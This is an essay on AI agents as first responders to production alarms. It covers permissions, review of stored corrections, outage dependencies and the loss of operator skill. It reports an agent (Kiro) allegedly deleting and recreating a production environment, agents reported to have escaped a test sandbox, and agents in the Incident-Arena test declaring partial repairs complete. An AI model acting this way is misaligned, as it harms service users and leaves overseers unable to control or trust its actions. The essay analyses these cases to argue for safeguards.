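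The agent has 107 playbooks, each for one situation. It keeps only an index of them loaded and opens the playbook that fits the alarm. In another incident, it matched every error to the server that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the service's cells. An engineer could have done the same analysis, but probably not in the middle of a weekend night.

The agent only read data in 96.9% of its tool calls. That percentage is a poor measure of risk, because an investigation with 200 calls would still include about six writes, and one bad write can cause harm. The agent's restricted permissions are better protection. Its credentials for the AWS accounts are read-only, and a person must review any code fix or new alarm threshold it drafts.

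Engineers' corrections are stored and added to every later session. This helps the agent improve, but it also means that one wrong correction can affect all of those sessions. The program that collects the corrections once accepted whatever text was pending. New corrections should therefore go through review and a staged release, like any other change.

The few successful investigations show that agents are well suited to reading and comparing large amounts of data, but they can't show how often the agent is wrong, and Somarouthu's team is describing its own product. Other companies' accounts have the same limitations. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes how Claude, asked why about 44 software tests had stopped running, traced the problem to a feature flag turned on that morning.

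Amazon also describes a less cautious design on an AWS blog. One agent diagnoses a problem and writes a repair plan, which automatically starts a second agent, Kiro. Kiro runs unattended and can write files and execute commands without asking for approval. The harm it could do depends on what its credentials allow.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, was interrupted in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make changes by itself, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the newspaper's figure, which GeekWire cites.

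Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". An engineer had used a role with broader permissions than expected, and Amazon said the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It also said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. According to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, Amazon added that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts.

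The two accounts are compatible, because Amazon's published statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose the deletion. The permissions were a fault, since any tool with that role could have deleted the environment. But if the newspaper's sources are right, the interruption required both the broad role and the agent's choice, much like the deletion at PocketOS. The role is easier to fix than the agent's behavior.

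A second incident is disputed. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that three employees linked an earlier outage to Amazon's Q Developer, another AI assistant. Amazon called the claim that the outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Stack points out that the company didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. A reviewer could well notice that a role's permissions are too broad, but an agent with approved access can still choose a bad action, because reviewing access once doesn't mean reviewing each action.

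### Should an agent answer the alarm first?

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should be the first responders and should wake a person only for something new. Companies set alarms cautiously to avoid waking engineers unnecessarily. If an agent investigates instead, they can set far more alarms and catch small problems early. Tane wants each investigation to end with a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects. He is building a company on this idea, but he suggests starting small by giving an agent read-only access, letting it investigate the noisiest alarm for two weeks, and comparing its conclusions with the engineers'.

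Lorin Hochstein, who worked on Netflix's automated failure experiments, replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He accepts that agents will resolve many incidents but worries about the one they can't handle. The agents may try to repair it, make it worse and call a person only after several failed attempts. That person then has to understand the original problem and everything the agents have done to it, possibly while they are still making changes. Hochstein expects more capable models to be harder to predict, and points to the OpenAI agents that escaped a test sandbox and broke into Hugging Face.

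Tane's plan depends on an agent recognising when it can't solve a problem, and the results from Incident-Arena are discouraging. Agents made only part of the repair in 595 runs on tasks with several faults, and in 549 of those they declared the work complete. The test gave no credit for calling a person, so agents might do better if they had that option. Still, the agent alone shouldn't decide when to call someone. A separate program can alert an engineer if the service hasn't recovered after ten minutes or two attempted repairs, and block further changes until the engineer responds.

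On this evidence, agents with read-only access are ready to investigate alarms, provided that people check a sample of the alarms the agents dismiss. The case for letting them make repairs unattended is much weaker. It is strongest for a short list of familiar, reversible actions, such as undoing the latest release, with the same limits on scope that ordinary automation needs.

### Operators who lose practice

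The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, designers automated whatever they could and left people to watch the machines and take over when something went wrong. This leaves people with the tasks that were too hard to automate, which they get little practice doing.

Suppose ten engineers share 200 incidents a year, so each handles 20. If agents resolve 95% of the incidents, each engineer handles only one a year, probably one of the hardest. Bainbridge notes that the first operators of an automated plant can rely on skills they learned through years of manual work, but later operators never acquire those skills. A company that adopts agents may therefore see no loss of skill until its experienced engineers leave.

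Someone who takes over suddenly also lacks a feel for the system's current state. Plant operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get it. An engineer woken by an agent has a written summary instead, and may have to decide within minutes. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If an agent restarts a leaking program every night, nobody may notice the leak until restarts are no longer enough.

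Google's *AI in SRE* calls it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially when they don't scale, and expects engineers to design the limits on agents and the data for testing them. That view is reasonable for routine repairs. But to design good limits, engineers need to know how systems fail, and many learn this by handling incidents.

Bainbridge recommends regular hands-on work or practice on simulators, and concludes that the most successful automation may need the most spending on operator training. Companies could leave some real incidents for people to handle. Engineers could also practice on the live systems built to test agents.

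### When the agent needs the service it must repair

The Kiro team's agent uses Kiro, so its requests pass through the servers it investigates. It can diagnose a fault that affects one model or a few cells, but it stops working if the whole request path fails. The large AWS outage of October 2025 also disrupted ChatGPT, so a company hosted on AWS whose incident agent relied on ChatGPT could have lost its servers and its agent at the same time.

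Besides a model, an agent needs logs, a way to log in and a network connection to the broken system. In the AWS outage of December 2021, an agent on the congested network would have had as little monitoring data as the engineers.

A second model hosted by another provider removes one shared dependency, but only if the agent's program, credentials and monitoring data are also available outside the failed system. Engineers need written procedures they can follow without an agent, and should practise them with the agent turned off.

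Agents can also add load during an outage. The Kiro team starts a session for each ticket, and a session can start further agents. One team's sessions are probably insignificant compared with customers' traffic. But if a large cloud region fails, agents at thousands of companies may start investigating at once and send requests to the same few model providers. Those providers could become overloaded even if the original fault didn't affect them. Each company can reduce this risk by limiting how many investigations run at once and grouping alarms that probably have the same cause.
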